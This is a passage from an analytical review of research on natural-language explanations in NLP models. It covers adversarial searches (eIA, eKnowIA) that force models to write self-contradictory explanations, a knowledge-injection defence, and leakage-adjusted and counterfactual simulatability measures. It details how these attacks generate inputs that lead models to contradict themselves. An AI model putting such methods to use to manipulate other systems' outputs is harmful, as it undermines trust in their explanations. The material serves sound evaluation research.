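| | Generated: A group of people walking down a street. | Contradiction | A family is not a group of people. |

In the family pair, "A family is not a group of people" is false in any context and contradicts the other explanation whatever the premise. The two explanations in the prisoner pair conflict only if they are about the same man, which depends on the context.

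The contradiction in the prisoner pair also depends on reading the explanations as claims about what the premise establishes. One says that the premise leaves open whether the man is a prisoner, and the other says that it settles the matter. This is the natural reading in natural language inference, where an explanation is supposed to say what follows from the premise. In strict logic, though, both sentences could be true, because a man who is not necessarily a prisoner may still be one. A program that compared the sentences without knowing the task might therefore miss the contradiction.

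In both pairs, the model also chose the wrong label for the generated hypothesis. Nothing in the premise establishes that the man is a prisoner or that the family is on a street, so both generated hypotheses should be neutral. In the snowboarding pair, the two labels cannot both be correct, because if it must be true that a guy is outside in the snow, it cannot be false that he is outside.

Camburu and colleagues were searching for contradictory explanations, not trying to change the labels. But they acknowledge that causing this model to write a contradictory explanation will probably change its label too, since it chooses the label from the explanation alone.

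The model's design also makes it easier to tell what went wrong than in the husky example. The network that chooses the label sees only the explanation, so it bases the label on a statement such as "Snowboarding is not done outside". The explanation may still misdescribe what caused the first network to write it. But when a false explanation leads to a wrong label, the decision process is faulty whether or not the explanation is also unfaithful. This doesn't apply to models that can choose an answer without using their explanation.

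Even in this model, the label is not always consistent with the explanation. For a premise about two women and a man eating, the search generated the hypothesis "Three women are sitting down eating." The model labelled this hypothesis neutral but generated the explanation "Two women and a man are three women", which would make the hypothesis true. The explanation contradicts the label, common sense and the model's explanation for the original hypothesis ("There are either two women and a man or three women").

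### How reliable is the count?

The estimate of 443 pairs depends on a sample of 100. If the true share of realistic hypotheses is between about 73% and 88%, as calculated earlier, the number of distinct pairs is between roughly 395 and 475, or 4.0% to 4.8% of the number of test instances. Camburu did the check herself, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often a second person would have agreed with her on which hypotheses were realistic.

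The correction may also be slightly too large. If several hypotheses lead to the same pair of explanations, it would be a mistake to discard the pair because one hypothesis is unrealistic. A single realistic hypothesis is enough to show that the model can contradict itself in a realistic situation.

A bigger weakness is that the check covered only whether the hypotheses were realistic. The researchers relied on the templates to guarantee that the explanations contradicted each other, but the dog example shows that the templates cannot guarantee this. One of the published pairs is borderline for the same reason. Given the premise "Biker riding through the forest", the model explained one answer with "Biker and man are different" and another with "A biker is a man." Most readers would probably take the first explanation to mean that the biker is not a man, which contradicts the second. But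 it could also mean only that the two words have different meanings, and then both explanations could be true.

The published figures don't show how many of the 540 pairs have this problem. The share may well be small, since most of the published examples are clear contradictions, but those examples were selected and may not be representative. The researchers could have found out with little extra work by also recording, for the same 100 pairs, whether the two explanations really contradicted each other. If 10% had not, for example, the estimate would have fallen from 443 to about 400.

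### What 4.51% measures

Camburu and colleagues report a success rate of 4.51% for their search, which is the number of distinct pairs of contradictory explanations divided by the number of test instances. The share of instances for which the search found a contradiction could be lower than this, because an instance that leads to three different contradictions can add three to the count. It could also be higher, because duplicate pairs are removed. If 20 instances all lead to "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", that pair is counted once. The share cannot exceed 10.6%, which is what it would be if each of the 1,044 contradictions came from a different instance. Jang and colleagues count each instance at most once, so their success rates are not directly comparable with this one.

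The rate also depends on the quality of the search. The search counts a contradiction only if the templates include the right statement, the reverse explainer finds a suitable hypothesis, and the model then uses exactly the expected words. Each requirement causes the search to miss some contradictions, so the model can almost certainly produce more than the search found. The researchers described their method as very simple and not fully optimised, and considered it alarming that the method still found so many contradictions.

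Their alarm that these contradictions exist is reasonable. A model trained on about 570,000 examples should not deny that a family is a group of people, and several hundred such cases are too many to dismiss as isolated accidents. But the researchers found none by reading, which suggests that the rate does not measure how often a user would encounter one.

The rate also does not show how often the explanations are wrong. Camburu and colleagues graded this model's explanations by hand in 2018 and judged about a third of those for correctly labelled items to be incorrect. An incorrect explanation adds to the count only if the search can also make the model write a contradictory one for the same premise. If a model always wrote that a family is not a group of people, the search would find no contradiction, even though the explanation is wrong.

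A low rate can therefore mean that the model is consistent or that the search is weak, and researchers cannot tell which from a single search. Running two searches on the same model gives them some evidence. When Jang and colleagues did this with a later model, their search found contradictions for almost six times as many instances as the original search.

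## How Jang et al. made the search faster and broader

Jang and colleagues kept most of the search that Camburu and colleagues had designed, but changed how it creates contradictory statements. Their version, eKnowIA (explanations Knowledge-grounded Inconsistency Attack), replaces the templates written by hand for e-SNLI with three general rules and word lookups in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. ConceptNet stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as {dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle}. It has over 8 million entities and over 21 million relations between them, according to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*.

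The remaining steps, including the reverse explainer and the requirement of an exact match, are the same.

### Three rules for creating contradictions

The examples below are inconsistencies that eKnowIA found in the model WT5-base. Jang and colleagues don't say which rule produced each one, but the wording makes it fairly clear.

| Rule | Original explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
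| Add or remove a negation | A dirt bike is a motorbike. | A dirt bike is not a motorbike. |
| Replace an adjective or adverb with its antonym | Hussars are professional riders. | Hussars are amateur riders. |
| Replace the final noun with an unrelated one | A water buffalo is an animal. | A water buffalo is a plant. |

**Negation.** Camburu and colleagues only removed negations, while Jang and colleagues also added them. To avoid ungrammatical results, they did so only in sentences with one of two simple forms. In "A is B" or "A are B", the program inserts "not". In "A has B" or "A have B", it adds "does not" or "do not" if B is a noun, so "A dog has fur" becomes "A dog does not have fur". The noun condition excludes sentences where "has" is an auxiliary verb, such as "A dog has eaten", which would become "A dog does not have eaten".

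A standard program labels each word with its part of speech, and the search then replaces an adjective or adverb with an antonym from ConceptNet. It replaces only one word at a time, since two replacements can cancel out. For example, replacing both adjectives in "A small dog is not a large dog" gives "A large dog is not a small dog", which is also true.

**Unrelated nouns.** The search replaces a noun with one that ConceptNet links to it by the relation "Antonym" or "DistinctFrom". It does this only for the last word of the explanation, because the part-of-speech program sometimes mislabelled words in the middle of a sentence.

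Unlike the templates, the rules work on any dataset with short English explanations, but they miss some cases the templates covered. For example, the templates can turn the earlier explanation "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" into a statement that he is one. The new negation rule would only delete "not", giving "The man is necessarily a prisoner", which the model is unlikely to write.

### Filtering out false contradictions

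ConceptNet contains errors, and some would make the search count compatible explanations as contradictory. For instance, ConceptNet lists "man" as an antonym of "person" and "flower" as distinct from "plant". Using the second triple, the search could turn "A rose is a flower" into "A rose is a plant" and count two true statements as an inconsistency.

To find such triples, Jang and colleagues read a random sample of 3,000 inconsistencies the search had detected. They report finding eight bad triples, though their published list has seven, and they excluded these from the search. They considered this few enough to keep using ConceptNet.

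The researchers also filter out pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, because replacing the last noun of a negative sentence doesn't create a contradiction. "A dog is a car" and "A dog is a bike" cannot both be true, but "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike" can.

### What stays fixed on CoS-E

On e-SNLI, Jang and colleagues kept the premise fixed and changed the hypothesis, as in the original search. CoS-E inputs are multiple-choice questions with three options, so the researchers fixed the question and the correct answer and let the search change the two wrong options. If the search could change all three options, it might remove the correct answer, and the model would then have to justify a wrong one.

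In one of the inconsistencies found in WT5-base, for example, the question is "When a person admits his mistakes, what are they doing?" and the original options are "act responsibly", "learn to swim" and "feel relieved". The model chooses the first and explains, "when a person admits his mistakes, they act responsibly." The search replaces "responsibly" with its antonym and gives the new statement to the reverse explainer, which produces "think critically" and "act irresponsibly" as the wrong options. The model now chooses "act irresponsibly" and explains, "when a person admits his mistakes, they act irresponsibly."

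The correct answer was still among the options, so the model was not forced to choose a wrong one. But the contradiction also depended on the reverse explainer adding the decisive word to the options, so a user would see this contradiction only if someone offered the model that particular wrong answer.

### Success rate and hit rate

Jang and colleagues use two measures:

success rate = N_c / |D_test|

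hit rate = |I_s| / |I_e|

N_c is the number of test instances for which the search finds at least one inconsistency, and |D_test| is the total number of test instances. |I_e| is the number of contradictory statements the search proposes, and |I_s| is the number of these that the model produces.

Suppose a test set has 100 instances and the search proposes nine statements for each, making 900. The model writes six of them, four for one instance and one each for two others. The search has succeeded on three instances, so the success rate is 3%, while the hit rate is 6/900, or 0.67%.

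The success rate is more informative about the model than the hit rate, which mostly measures how efficient the search is. A search can raise its hit rate without finding more contradictions by proposing fewer statements that are unlikely to lead to one.

### The two searches on the same model

Jang and colleagues ran both searches on WT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. They didn't run the original search on their other models because it took too long.

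| Dataset | Search | Time | Success rate | Hits / statements proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original (eIA) | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 / 24 million |
| e-SNLI | eKnowIA | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 / 88,000 |
| CoS-E | Original (eIA) | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 / 5 million |
| CoS-E | eKnowIA | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 / 11,000 |

On e-SNLI, the new search was 360 times faster and succeeded on almost six times as many instances. About one in 59 of its proposed statements was a hit, compared with one in 62,500 for the original search.

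The new search is faster mainly because it proposes fewer statements. If the researchers used all 9,824 test pairs, the original search proposed about 2,400 statements per explanation and the new one about nine. Jang and colleagues do not explain why the original search proposed so many more than the 63 statements the templates produced in the example about a dog in a park.

The success rate is probably higher because of how the statements are worded. The new rules usually change one word of a sentence the model has already written, so the result is close to how the model normally writes. The templates often produce awkward sentences, and most of those guesses fail.

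The comparison on e-SNLI is convincing because both searches ran on the same model and the gap is large. The CoS-E comparison is much weaker. Its test set is CoS-E's 950 development questions, so the success rates correspond to nine instances for the new search and three for the original. Jang et al. also don't say how they applied templates written for the three e-SNLI labels to multiple-choice questions.

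To adjust the e-SNLI results for unnatural hypotheses, the researchers read 50 generated hypotheses for each model, judged 84% of those for WT5-base to be natural, and reduced the number of inconsistencies accordingly. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. That would put the adjusted success rate between about 11% and 14%, still far above 2.19%. The researchers do not report a separate check of the original search's hypotheses.

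These figures are not comparable with the 4.51% that Camburu and colleagues reported, because that figure counts distinct pairs of explanations and describes an older model. Comparing it with WT5-base's 2.19% or 12.88% therefore doesn't show whether WT5-base is more or less consistent than the 2018 model.

Each search can also find contradictions that the other misses, and the researchers don't report how many instances at least one of them caught.

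### Do better explanations contradict each other less?

Jang and colleagues ran eKnowIA on three models. The last column gives the e-ViL score, which is based on people's ratings of whether an explanation justifies the answer.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | e-ViL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 90.7% | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 90.6% | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
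| CoS-E | CAGE | 61.4% | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 65.1% | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |

They conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer inconsistencies, because on CoS-E people rated WT5-base's explanations higher than CAGE's, but the search found contradictions for more than twice as large a share of instances with WT5-base.

The search succeeded on only nine questions for WT5-base and four for CAGE. If it were equally likely to succeed on either model, 13 successes would split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

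On e-SNLI, NILE had a higher e-ViL score than WT5-base, indicating better explanations, and was also more consistent. The search's success rate on NILE was about a quarter of its rate on WT5-base (roughly 307 instances versus 1,265), a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

NILE may be less consistent than its success rate suggests, though, because its hit rate was higher than WT5-base's. If the search had proposed 88,000 statements for NILE too, a hit rate of 2.27% would mean about 2,000 hits from only 307 instances, or 6.5 per instance, compared with about 1.2 for WT5-base. More likely, the search proposed far fewer statements for NILE because fewer of its explanations fitted the rules. Part of NILE's advantage may therefore come from the form of its sentences. Jang and colleagues don't report how many statements the search proposed for NILE, so readers can't tell how large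 that part is.

The researchers' conclusion is still logically correct, since plausibility and consistency are separate properties. But the experiment gives little evidence about how often quality and consistency diverge in practice, and the larger of the two comparisons suggests that they can improve together.

### Are the flagged pairs really contradictions?

One inconsistency found in CAGE involves the question "What does a stove do to the place that it's in?" The model first explains, "a stove heats the room." After the search changes the wrong options, it chooses "heat the outside" and explains, "a stove heats the outside." The second explanation answers the question poorly, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, because a stove could heat both a room and the air outside. A reader could still count them as inconsistent by assuming both describe the place where the stove stands,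 which can't be indoors and outdoors at once. That assumption comes from the question and isn't in either explanation.

The problem comes from the rule about nouns. Replacing the noun in a sentence of the form "A is B" creates a contradiction if nothing can be both B and the replacement. For example, a water buffalo cannot be both an animal and a plant. With most other verbs, both sentences can be true. A dog can chase both a cat and a bird, even though no cat is a bird. Filtering out incorrect triples doesn't solve this, because sentences about two things can be compatible even when ConceptNet correctly lists the things as different.

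Another pair from CAGE has the same weakness. For a question about what a good interview might cause someone to feel, the model generated "hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel hope" to explain one answer and "hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel fear" to explain another. Both explanations are bad, but they don't contradict each other, because hope could be the only cause of both feelings.

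The search succeeded on only four CoS-E questions for CAGE, so leaving out these two doubtful pairs would reduce its count to two. Jang and colleagues published pairs for three of the four questions, and the third pair, "the sun produces heat and light" and "the sun produces heat and darkness," is a clearer contradiction.

They also published four of WT5-base's nine pairs. Three are clear contradictions, including the pair about admitting mistakes. The fourth is "Crabs live in bodies of water" and "Crabs live in bodies of earth", which could both be true. If the five unpublished pairs are genuine, excluding this one leaves eight for WT5-base, so stricter counting could strengthen the claim that the better-rated model was less consistent.

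Most published examples on e-SNLI have the form "A is B" and are clear contradictions. Exceptions include the pair "Some dogs implies multiple dogs" and "Some dogs implies not many dogs", which came from a later version of NILE. These two statements are compatible, since three dogs are multiple dogs but not many.

The researchers checked whether the generated inputs were natural, but they don't report what share of the detected pairs were real contradictions. They read 3,000 of these pairs and could have calculated the share if they had also counted the false ones. On CoS-E, a program checked naturalness only by looking for answer options that were common filler words or repeated the correct answer, so "bodies of earth" passed as natural.

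### Adding facts to the input

Jang and colleagues noticed that inconsistent explanations usually contradicted common sense. For example, a model that calls a water buffalo an animal in one explanation and a plant in another has both contradicted itself and made a factual error. They therefore tried to reduce inconsistencies by giving models relevant facts from ConceptNet, a method they call KNOW.

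The program finds the entities in the context part of the input, such as the dog and the snow in a premise. For each entity, it retrieves every triple that contains it and selects the one with the highest score:

s_j = w_j × N / N_r

Here, w_j is ConceptNet's weight for triple j, N is the total number of triples retrieved for the entity, and N_r is the number of those with the same relation as triple j. The formula comes from Xu and colleagues, who took it from an earlier method by Lin. It favours relations that are rare among the retrieved triples.

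Suppose the program retrieves four triples for "dog", with these invented weights:

| Triple | Weight | Triples with this relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {dog, IsA, animal} | 2 | 3 | 2 × 4/3 = 2.67 |
| {dog, IsA, mammal} | 1 | 3 | 1 × 4/3 = 1.33 |
| {dog, IsA, pet} | 1 | 3 | 1 × 4/3 = 1.33 |
| {dog, DistinctFrom, cat} | 1 | 1 | 1 × 4/1 = 4.00 |

The program selects {dog, DistinctFrom, cat}, even though {dog, IsA, animal} has twice the weight, because "DistinctFrom" occurs only once. Jang and colleagues define N slightly differently, as the sum of N_r over all the triples, which in this example is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 instead of 4. The choice of triple stays the same, since N multiplies every score for an entity equally.

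The program then turns the selected triples into ordinary sentences and adds them to the input after the word "Context:". For instance, {dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle} becomes a statement that a dirt bike is a motorcycle.

The formula doesn't measure whether a fact is useful for the question. In the dirt bike example, the program also added {air, HasA, oxygen} and {desert, MannerOf, leave}. The second fact seems to be about the verb "to desert" rather than the place. Xu and colleagues had used only ten types of relation, because ConceptNet contains many weak ones. The examples from Jang and colleagues include types outside that list, such as "RelatedTo" and "DerivedFrom".

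### How much the facts helped

Success rates fell for every model. The table gives the approximate number of instances in brackets. For e-SNLI, these numbers are estimates adjusted for unnatural hypotheses.

| Dataset | Model | Success rate before | Success rate with KNOW | Reported as significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 3.13% (307) | 2.42% (238) | Yes |
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 12.88% (1,265) | 11.45% (1,125) | No |
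| CoS-E | CAGE | 0.42% (4) | 0.11% (1) | Yes |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 0.95% (9) | 0.84% (8) | Yes |

Hit rates also fell in all four cases, and Jang and colleagues report every reduction as significant. People rated the explanations at least as highly as before, though only WT5-base's improvement on e-SNLI was significant.

The significance results for success rates are hard to accept as they stand. Neither a reduction from nine questions to eight nor one from four to one can be significant in any ordinary comparison of two proportions. Jang and colleagues say they used a t-test but do not say what values they compared.

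For WT5-base on e-SNLI, the reduction in success rate could be chance, so Jang and colleagues were right not to claim it. A simple comparison of the two rates would give a significant result if they were exact counts, but each depends on a naturalness check of 50 hypotheses, which adds uncertainty.

The researchers also report that the KNOW models "defended against 58%" of the examples on which the search had originally succeeded. An example counts as defended if the search found at least one inconsistency with the original model and none with the KNOW model. On average, 20% of the inconsistent examples that remained were ones on which the search had not succeeded before.

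These percentages imply a larger improvement than the table shows. If the search originally succeeded on 100 instances and KNOW defends 58 of them, 42 remain. If those 42 make up 80% of the new total, the total is 52.5, so the number of inconsistent instances has fallen by almost half. But success rates fell by only 23% for NILE, 11% for WT5-base on e-SNLI and 12% for WT5-base on CoS-E. Only CAGE, with its four cases, improved by more than half. Weighting the models equally does not remove the discrepancy. The researchers may have calculated the percentages on a different basis, but they do not describe one, so the success rates are the safer guide to how much KNOW helped.

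A defended example may also still contain a contradiction that the search can no longer find. The added facts changed CAGE's original explanation about the sun from "the sun produces heat and light" to "light and heat are two forms of energy," so the search had a different sentence to contradict and a different list of statements to try. In this case the explanation for the changed question also improved, to "the sun produces heat and light," but in other cases a change in wording alone could cause the search to fail.

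Jang and colleagues considered the more specific objection that the defence might supply the same facts the search uses. If the search replaced "cat" with "dog" because of {dog, DistinctFrom, cat}, a model given this triple would have an unfair advantage. They found that the search reused only 0.3% of the triples on e-SNLI and none on CoS-E, so direct overlap cannot explain much of the improvement.

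It is less clear that the models used the facts as intended. For a premise about a dog looking at water, NILE originally produced both "A dog is not a bird" and "A dog is a bird." The version with KNOW received {dog, DistinctFrom, cat} and no longer contradicted itself. Jang and colleagues suggest that it inferred that dogs also differ from other animals. That is possible, but any change to the input can alter a model's output, and they did not test whether irrelevant facts would have had the same effect.

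Some of the added facts did not help, and may have done harm. In one failed defence, WT5-base received the triple {feet, HasA, fingerprints} for a premise about a family feeling ocean waves at their feet. It explained first that the waves imply the family is at the beach, and then that the waves imply the family is not. In a new inconsistency, the model received {sand, RelatedTo, rock} and wrote that a sandy area is made of stone. Jang and colleagues think such facts confused the models.

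*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of questions about pictures, had similar trouble with relevance. It had GPT-4o write brief background knowledge for each question and added this to the model's input. The added knowledge helped when an attack replaced words with synonyms. For example, a statement about dress sleeves was useful when "dress" in the question was changed to "gown". But for another question about a dress, GPT-4o wrote about a photograph that became famous in 2015 because people disagreed about the colours of the dress in it.

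Yeh and colleagues mostly measured how similar the explanations were to human-written references and did not count contradictory pairs. Their results therefore support the general idea of adding knowledge but do not replicate the findings about KNOW.

### Retesting with the same search

These results describe models that are now mainly of historical interest, so the 12.88% success rate for WT5-base is not an estimate for any current model. CAGE dates from 2019, NILE and WT5-base from 2020, and all three needed training on human-written explanations. Jang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger versions of WT5. Yeh and colleagues also used a small, older model, DistilGPT2, and left large vision-language models for future work.

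Researchers could run eKnowIA on a current model, and any genuine contradiction it found would show that the model can still contradict itself about a fixed scene or question. They could also test the model on the published inputs that caused older models to fail. This would take little effort and would show whether those particular faults remain, but the inputs come from a search for failures in other models, so passing would be only weak evidence that the model has no new faults.

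A low success rate would be hard to interpret. The rules work best on short sentences such as "A dog is an animal", but a current model may write a whole paragraph, and Jang and colleagues did not test long explanations. Even if the search proposed a suitable contradiction, a long explanation would almost never match it word for word, so the success rate could be close to zero for a model that contradicts itself often. Jang and colleagues also warn that languages other than English may need new rules.

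Asking the model for one short sentence would make exact matches more likely, but the result would apply only to explanations in that form. Replacing exact matching with a program that recognises contradictions, as Camburu and colleagues suggested, would avoid this limit. But the new success rates would be comparable with those from 2023 only if researchers also retested the old models.

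## Whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

Unlike an inconsistency search, which compares a model's explanations with each other, measures of simulatability compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. An observer uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs, and the measure checks those predictions against the real outputs.

### Simulatability gain and label leakage

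The observer's accuracy means little on its own, because many outputs are easy to guess. Most people who read "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors" would expect a competent model to answer entailment, whatever its explanation. Researchers therefore subtract the accuracy that the observer reaches without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

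If an observer correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers from the inputs alone and 78% with the explanations, the gain is 8 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observer.

The subtraction does not correct for label leakage. An explanation that reads "The answer is entailment" achieves the largest possible gain without giving a reason. Leakage is usually subtler. In e-SNLI, for example, the common wording "X implies Y" reveals the entailment label even to someone who has not seen the two sentences. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% of the time in CoS-E.

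They do not consider an explanation that leaks the answer to be bad. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model answers "exhaustion" and explains that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. That answer would be hard to justify without using the word. But when an observer predicts "exhaustion", nobody can tell whether the observer followed the reason or copied the answer.

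### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

To separate the two, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer. They randomly withheld either the input or the explanation during training, so the same observer could later predict the output from both or from either alone. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone.

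For each item, let a be 1 if the observer is right with both the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong. Let b be the same for the input alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is then

LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over the items that do not leak,

LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over the items that leak,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the observer gets nine more answers right with the explanations than without, a gain of 10 points. On the other ten, it gets one fewer right, a loss of 10 points. The raw gain is (9 − 1)/100, or 8 points, but the adjusted score is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. The raw gain makes the explanations look useful, although they helped only when they gave away the answer.

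Because both groups have equal weight, each of the ten non-leaking items in this example counts as much as nine leaking ones. If nearly every explanation leaks, the score depends on a few items, and if every explanation leaks, it is undefined.

Hase and colleagues compared human-written explanations with those from four model designs. The table gives LAS scores in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. In the first row, the observer had to predict the label people had chosen.

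| Source of the explanation | LAS, e-SNLI | Observer's accuracy, e-SNLI | BLEU, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | – | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| One network that explains without being given its answer | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | 19.5 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| One network that answers, then explains | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | 19.4 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| A network that explains, then a second that answers | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 20.0 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
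| An explanation for every option, then a choice between them | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 20.9 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

The BLEU scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, while the LAS scores on e-SNLI range from −15.8 to 6.7. The network with the lowest LAS score writes its explanation without being given its own answer. The explanation can therefore support a different answer, and an observer who follows it will then mispredict the network's answer.

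The observer predicted 99.97% of the answers from the network that answers first, but that network's adjusted score is barely distinguishable from zero. The score's confidence interval is wide, probably because so few of the network's explanations did not leak its answer. On both datasets, explanations from the last design, which resembles NILE, helped this observer about as much as people's explanations did.

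Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated with the model observer's at 0.53, but the gains on individual items correlated at only 0.29. Of the 159 items where the explanation corrected the model observer's prediction, it corrected the person's in only 50. In most of the others, it made no difference to the person, often because they could already predict the answer from the input. The gain for a model observer is therefore only a rough guide to the gain for a person.

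Crowd workers rated some of the same explanations on a five-point scale, and their ratings did not follow the LAS scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could recover the answer from the explanation alone. The effect was small (average ratings of 3.21 versus 3.02 on e-SNLI), but it suggests that people who rate plausibility partly reward explanations that restate the answer.

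### Measuring new information

LAS counts only whether a prediction is right, so an explanation that adds a useful fact and one that merely repeats the question can receive the same score. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare probabilities. They first combine the question and the answer into a "vacuous" explanation, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer y from this vacuous sentence b, and another predicts it from b together with the real explanation r. The score is

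REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where g and g′ are the probabilities the two models give to the answer. If the real explanation raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. A score of zero means that the explanation adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means that it does not support the answer.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that the vacuous sentence already contains the answer, so little may be left for a good explanation to add. Their method tries to remove the leak:

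1. A small, simple model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably the ones that leak.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer.
3. An evaluator learns from all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever changes between them.
4. The score is the average increase in the log probability of the correct answer when the evaluator has the explanation.

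The test used yes-or-no questions that come with lists of relevant facts, such as "People can ride horses." A good measure should give the facts about the same score with or without the added sentence "The answer is True", and should give that sentence alone a low score. The measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Explanation | Raw gain in accuracy | LAS | REV | RORA |
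|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA passes the test, though Jiang and colleagues designed both. They also report that RORA ranks explanations from four language models in the same order as people do. This is weaker support for RORA, because the raw gain in accuracy produces the same ranking.

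Both measures assess how well an explanation supports an answer, not whether the model that wrote it would behave accordingly. For example, the keyword model from the first section could score well with the explanation "A dog is an animal".

### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works.

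Even a true explanation can lead a reader to predict the model's answers incorrectly. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich (a BLT) in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when asked about pork belly, it said that is not hard to find there.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues call these related questions counterfactuals, and call one simulatable if the explanation lets a reader infer the model's answer to it. They define two scores over the simulatable counterfactuals:

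precision = share for which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two counterfactuals

For instance, suppose the counterfactuals for the explanation "all birds can fly" are whether penguins, ostriches and sparrows can fly. The reader expects the answer to be yes each time, but the model's answer is yes only for sparrows, so precision is 1/3. One of the similarity measures ignores common words such as "can" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both. Each pair of questions has three distinct words and shares only "fly", so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3. An explanation about sparrows alone would apply to a narrower set of questions and usually have lower generality.

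The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on a task where the model chooses the better of two replies to a post. Language models wrote ten counterfactuals for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each explanation on the other task. Three crowd workers judged what each StrategyQA explanation implied about the answer, and GPT-4 did this for the other task.

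| Task | Explanation | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-4 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| StrategyQA | After the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | Before the answer | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Choosing a reply | After the answer | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Explaining before answering made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected it to help. They call the precision low because guessing would be right half the time on a question with two possible answers.

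A comparison with readers who had no explanation would have been more informative, but the study did not include one. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly on average. If the counterfactuals were about as hard as the original questions, someone who ignored the explanations and predicted the true answer might therefore have been right about three quarters of the time, compared with the average precision of 79.8%.

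A separate check shows that precision falls when explanations are bad. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The drop shows that a wrong explanation misleads readers, but it doesn't measure how much a normal one helps them.

Some of the errors also have causes other than the explanation, because readers had to fill gaps with general knowledge that the model may lack. For example, a model might output the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks and then answer "no" when asked whether pigs can. The answer may be inconsistent with the explanation, or the model may not have learned that pigs are omnivores. The researchers counted both cases against the explanation because testing the model's knowledge for every counterfactual would take too long.

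### Precision and plausibility

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. They compared the four explanations for each question (two models, each explaining before and after the answer) and found almost no relationship between plausibility and precision. The average correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for predicting the models' behaviour.

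The researchers argue that noise cannot account for the near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision, since two people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. But that figure does not measure noise in the precision scores. Fewer than six in ten of the StrategyQA counterfactuals were simulatable, so each precision score is based on about six yes-or-no results. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, a score based on six results will typically be off by about 16 points. The near-zero correlation is therefore better evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one.

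Precision did not correlate with generality either. A broad explanation lets a reader predict more kinds of answer, but the predictions are no more or less likely to be right. Evaluations need to report both scores together, because a model could achieve high precision with explanations so narrow that they apply to almost nothing else.

### Summaries and medical advice

Readers can't predict a paragraph of output word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore break each explanation into small pieces of information. For a news summary, the pieces might be "the key event" and "quotes from officials". They count a new article as simulatable if it contains all the pieces, and define precision as the share of those pieces that appear in the model's summary of the article. For medical questions, they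 separate the patient's details, which must appear in the new question, from the recommendations, which should appear in the new answer.

Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its news summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for those of its medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that models explain skills better than they explain how they apply knowledge.

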